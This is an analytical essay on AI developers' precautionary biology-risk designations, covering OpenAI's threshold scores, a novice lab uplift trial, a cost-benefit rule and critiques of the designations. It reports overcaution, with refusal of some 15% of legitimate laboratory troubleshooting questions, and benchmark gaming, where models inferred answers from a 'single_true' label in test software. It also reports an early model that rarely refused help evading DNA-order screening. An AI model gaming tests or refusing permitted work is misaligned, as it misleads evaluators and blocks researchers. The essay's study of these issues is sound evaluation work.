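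The published scores do not explain the change. OpenAI used the same four tests for the High threshold in July and September. Models trained to be careful refuse some questions, so OpenAI also calculated an upper bound by counting refusals as correct.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.5% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
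| Published protocols | 54% | 43.5% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 84.1%, refusals counted as correct | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.0% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Both times, three of the four results were above the threshold. OpenAI thought two of those three tests, tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench, might be saturated and was considering retiring them. That would leave the virology questions, which Astra passed, and the published protocols, which it failed. The virology result is weak evidence of High capability because o3 had scored 44% in the same format and OpenAI still placed it below the High threshold.

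The upper bound can also rise without a gain in capability. A model gets credit for questions it refuses, so training it to refuse more raises the bound. OpenAI attributed most of the large jumps in Astra's reported scores to this training. Crediting refusals is sensible for a company trying not to underestimate a model, but the resulting score is weak evidence that the model has crossed a threshold.

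Outside testers found no leap in November either. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) described "mixed changes" from earlier models "rather than a distinct step change in biological capabilities". Mowshowitz noted that results on the High-level tests had fallen slightly. OpenAI may have judged that a year of accumulated evidence was enough, or it may have changed its definitions when it rewrote its framework. Someone comparing the July and November summaries would probably assume that a study in between had settled the question.

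### The higher threshold in biology

OpenAI has been less willing to act on doubt about the Critical threshold in biology. In July, it ran three tests of whether GPT-5.6 could help design new biological agents. None of the scores passed the indicative thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that the models need not be treated as Critical. In September, it replaced two of the tests and added another, and Astra passed none of the four.

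The retired tests show how a test can go wrong without anyone noticing. In one, the model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target without being told how many there were. Some versions of the model worked out the number from a label in the test software that contained the words "single_true".

OpenAI set the thresholds for the new tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that this was difficult. Astra came closest to a threshold on the test of predicting whether altered virus shells would package their contents correctly, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. That is 88% of the threshold, about as close as Opus 4 came to Anthropic's cutoff when Anthropic decided it could not rule out ASL-3. However, the two scales measure different things, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same as Astra, so scores were not rising towards the threshold.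 But OpenAI had little basis for knowing that 0.600 was the right threshold.

OpenAI's reluctance may reflect the more serious consequences of a false alarm at the Critical level, although it accepted some of those consequences in cybersecurity when it restricted work on Astra in August 2026.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong and colleagues directly tested the worry behind the 2025 designations in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They had 153 novices attempt a series of biological tasks in a physical laboratory, some with language models from mid-2025 and others without. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with the models and 6.6% of those without.

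The researchers later fitted a statistical model to the individual task results and estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is the best evidence so far that mid-2025 models did not greatly change what novices could do in a laboratory. Models of that generation were already outscoring expert virologists on written questions, so the result also suggests that scores on such questions are a poor guide to how much a model helps in practice. It supports the earlier argument that hands-on skill is a serious barrier.

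The study was too small to rule out that the models helped. The completion rates correspond to about 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without. With only nine successes in total, the rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.8 times the rate without it. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take roughly 320 people per group, about four times as many as took part.

The estimate of 1.4 for individual tasks is also ambiguous. It is halfway between 1 (no help) and 2 (a doubling) on a logarithmic scale, so the data fit both about equally well. Small gains can also accumulate. If a project required three tasks in a row and AI made success 1.4 times as likely on each, finishing the project would be about 2.7 times as likely (1.4³). The completion rates show no such gain, but they are too uncertain to exclude it.

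The participants also differed from the people OpenAI's experts had worried about most, who were researchers with laboratory experience and unusually persistent novices. The trial provides little evidence about either group or about the models of 2026. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 and concluded that it could give substantial uplift to some people, including laboratory experts with limited computing experience, although the model's judgement had important weaknesses.

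The trial makes it less likely that Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent had crossed a threshold defined by help to novices. It does not make the companies' 2025 decisions mistakes, since they had to decide before such evidence existed. An interval that reaches 2.62 would also have been weak support for ruling out the threshold under Anthropic's 2025 policy.

OpenAI's response to this kind of evidence is unclear. The biology section of its GPT-5.6 card mentions "previous wet-lab uplift studies" as part of the assessment but gives no results from them.

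### When doubt is enough to act

The case for precaution can be written as a simple rule. A developer should designate a model when

p × L × r > C

where p is the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, L is the expected loss if it has and the developer adds no further safeguards, r is the share of that loss the safeguards would prevent, and C is their cost. L already includes the chance that someone tries to misuse the model and succeeds.

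Suppose the safeguards cost 1 unit, the loss would be 1,000 units and the safeguards would prevent half of it. The developer should then adopt them if p is greater than 1 / (1,000 × 0.5), or 0.2%. If the loss would be only 20 units, p has to exceed 10%.

Under this rule, safeguards can be justified even for a model that is probably harmless. The planning trial for Opus 4 left a chance of about 29% to 43% that the true uplift was above Anthropic's cutoff, depending on what the company meant by its ± figures. Either probability is high enough to justify the safeguards under both sets of values.

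Claude Sonnet 4 is a harder case. Its chance was between 0.5% and 20%, so for a potential loss of 1,000 units, the rule would have required protections on every reading of the figures. For a loss of 20 units, it would have required them only on the most pessimistic reading. Clearing Sonnet 4 was therefore reasonable only if Anthropic thought the potential loss was modest, the protections were expensive, or its other evidence had reduced the chance substantially.

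The same arithmetic applies when a developer considers lifting a designation. Suppose it puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 30% before a trial. To get that chance below 0.2%, it would need a trial result about 210 times as likely for a harmless model as for a dangerous one. A result about 4 times as likely would bring it below 10%.

Hong and colleagues' estimate gives a rough idea of how strong real evidence can be. If a harmless model gives no uplift on a task and a dangerous one gives an uplift of 2.8, the trial's result would be about 6 times as likely with a harmless model as with a dangerous one. That lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 30% to about 7%, which would justify lifting the protections in the second example but not in the first. The 2.8 cutoff comes from Anthropic's planning trial, which measured something else. If an uplift of 2 counts as dangerous,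 the result barely changes the chance.

The rule's weakness is that nobody knows L, so people who agree about the test results can still disagree about the decision if they assume different losses. With a large enough L, the rule also leads to designating almost every model, since no practical test can show that the chance is below a tiny fraction of a percent. A developer can partly avoid this by matching safeguards to the level of doubt, for example by starting with inexpensive monitoring and adding stronger restrictions as the chance rises.

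The value of r is also easy to overestimate. Safeguards on one model prevent less harm if attackers can switch to an equally capable model without protections. If half of all attackers would switch, r in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the required chance doubles to 0.4%.

Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, and SecureBio caught a similar problem before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. An early version of the model rarely refused requests for help evading DNA-order screening when the classifiers that screen conversations were turned off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers would have covered for the model's failure to refuse.

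### Blocked legitimate work

The most concrete objection to precaution is that safeguards also obstruct people with good reasons to ask. OpenAI's scores allow an estimate of how often. The gap between Astra's two scores on TroubleshootingBench implies that the model refused about 15% of the questions, which come from procedures scientists had used in their own laboratories. It refused about 4% of the questions on published protocols and about 27% of the tacit knowledge questions, but the tacit knowledge questions deal directly with stages of making a weapon.

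Safeguards interfere much less with clearly harmless requests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model answered 99% of safe biology prompts. It refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refused over 90%. Safeguards therefore mostly hinder dual-use work, where a virologist and an attacker might ask the same question.

The complaint is stronger in cybersecurity, but there it is no longer mainly about precaution. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted its stricter limits restrict some legitimate research into software flaws. OpenAI also said that the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra on permitted cyber tasks, despite being more capable. By then, OpenAI had determined that its models were Critical in cybersecurity, so it would have needed strict safeguards under any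 policy.

Developers have mainly responded by giving vetted users more access. Anthropic has a verification programme for biology, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for a life sciences model. OpenAI also lets users retry a blocked GPT-5.6 request on a less capable model. These measures reduce C, but they help a researcher at a well-known institute more than a student or an independent scientist, who may find it harder to prove that their work is legitimate.

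### Warnings as marketing

Some critics suspect that developers' warnings are a form of advertising. Daily Sabah reported several examples in June 2026. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and of seeking regulation to sideline its competitors. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has made similar arguments. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, said that talk of a slowdown at Anthropic and OpenAI "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing". Both companies had announced that month that they had filed preliminary papers to sell shares to the public.

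These critics were discussing self-improving AI and a possible industry slowdown, not biological designations. Their point still applies to public statements such as Anthropic's claim that its modelling suggested someone might use AI to synthesise something like COVID. The small uplift in the laboratory trial gives sceptics a reason to discount such statements.

The argument works less well against the designations themselves, because a company that only wanted attention could issue the warning and skip the safeguards. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic assigned about 5% of its staff to security and related work. Some of this work would have made commercial sense anyway, since customers want secure models. Ho and Berg note that companies also have the opposite incentive, to test or report less so that they avoid extra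 restrictions.

Motive also has little bearing on whether a warning is true. Outsiders can judge a designation by the evidence the company publishes.

### Designations that never end

The record since 2025 partly supports the complaint that precautionary designations are permanent in practice. OpenAI has kept its leading models at High in biology since ChatGPT agent. With GPT-5.6, it extended the designation for the first time to smaller and faster models in the same family. Google is the exception. It cleared Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, though it kept safeguards on the next model.

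There is a reasonable explanation for this. By the time a developer could finish a long study of one model, it has usually released a stronger one, so clearing the old model would be of little use. The cost rule also explains why a developer might keep the protections after a reassuring but uncertain result. Neither is a reason to skip the study, which would still show whether the tests are accurate and whether the protections justify the burden they place on legitimate users.

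A related objection is that the label lets a developer avoid ever making a finding. By "treating as High", a company can sound responsible without stating that its product can help someone make a biological weapon, a statement that might worry customers, regulators and investors. The label also removes some of the pressure to pay for a conclusive trial. OpenAI wrote in both July and September 2026 that laboratory studies might change its conclusion, without naming a study or a date.

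A precautionary designation protects a company's users as well as a confirmed one does, at least if the company applies all the safeguards its framework requires. But a government deciding how to regulate weaker models, or a developer with a similar model and fewer safeguards, would act differently if it knew that the capability was real.

Developers could answer much of this objection by attaching an expiry date to each designation. For example, a company could commit to publishing, within a year, either a finding or an explanation of what evidence is still missing, and keep the safeguards in place in the meantime.
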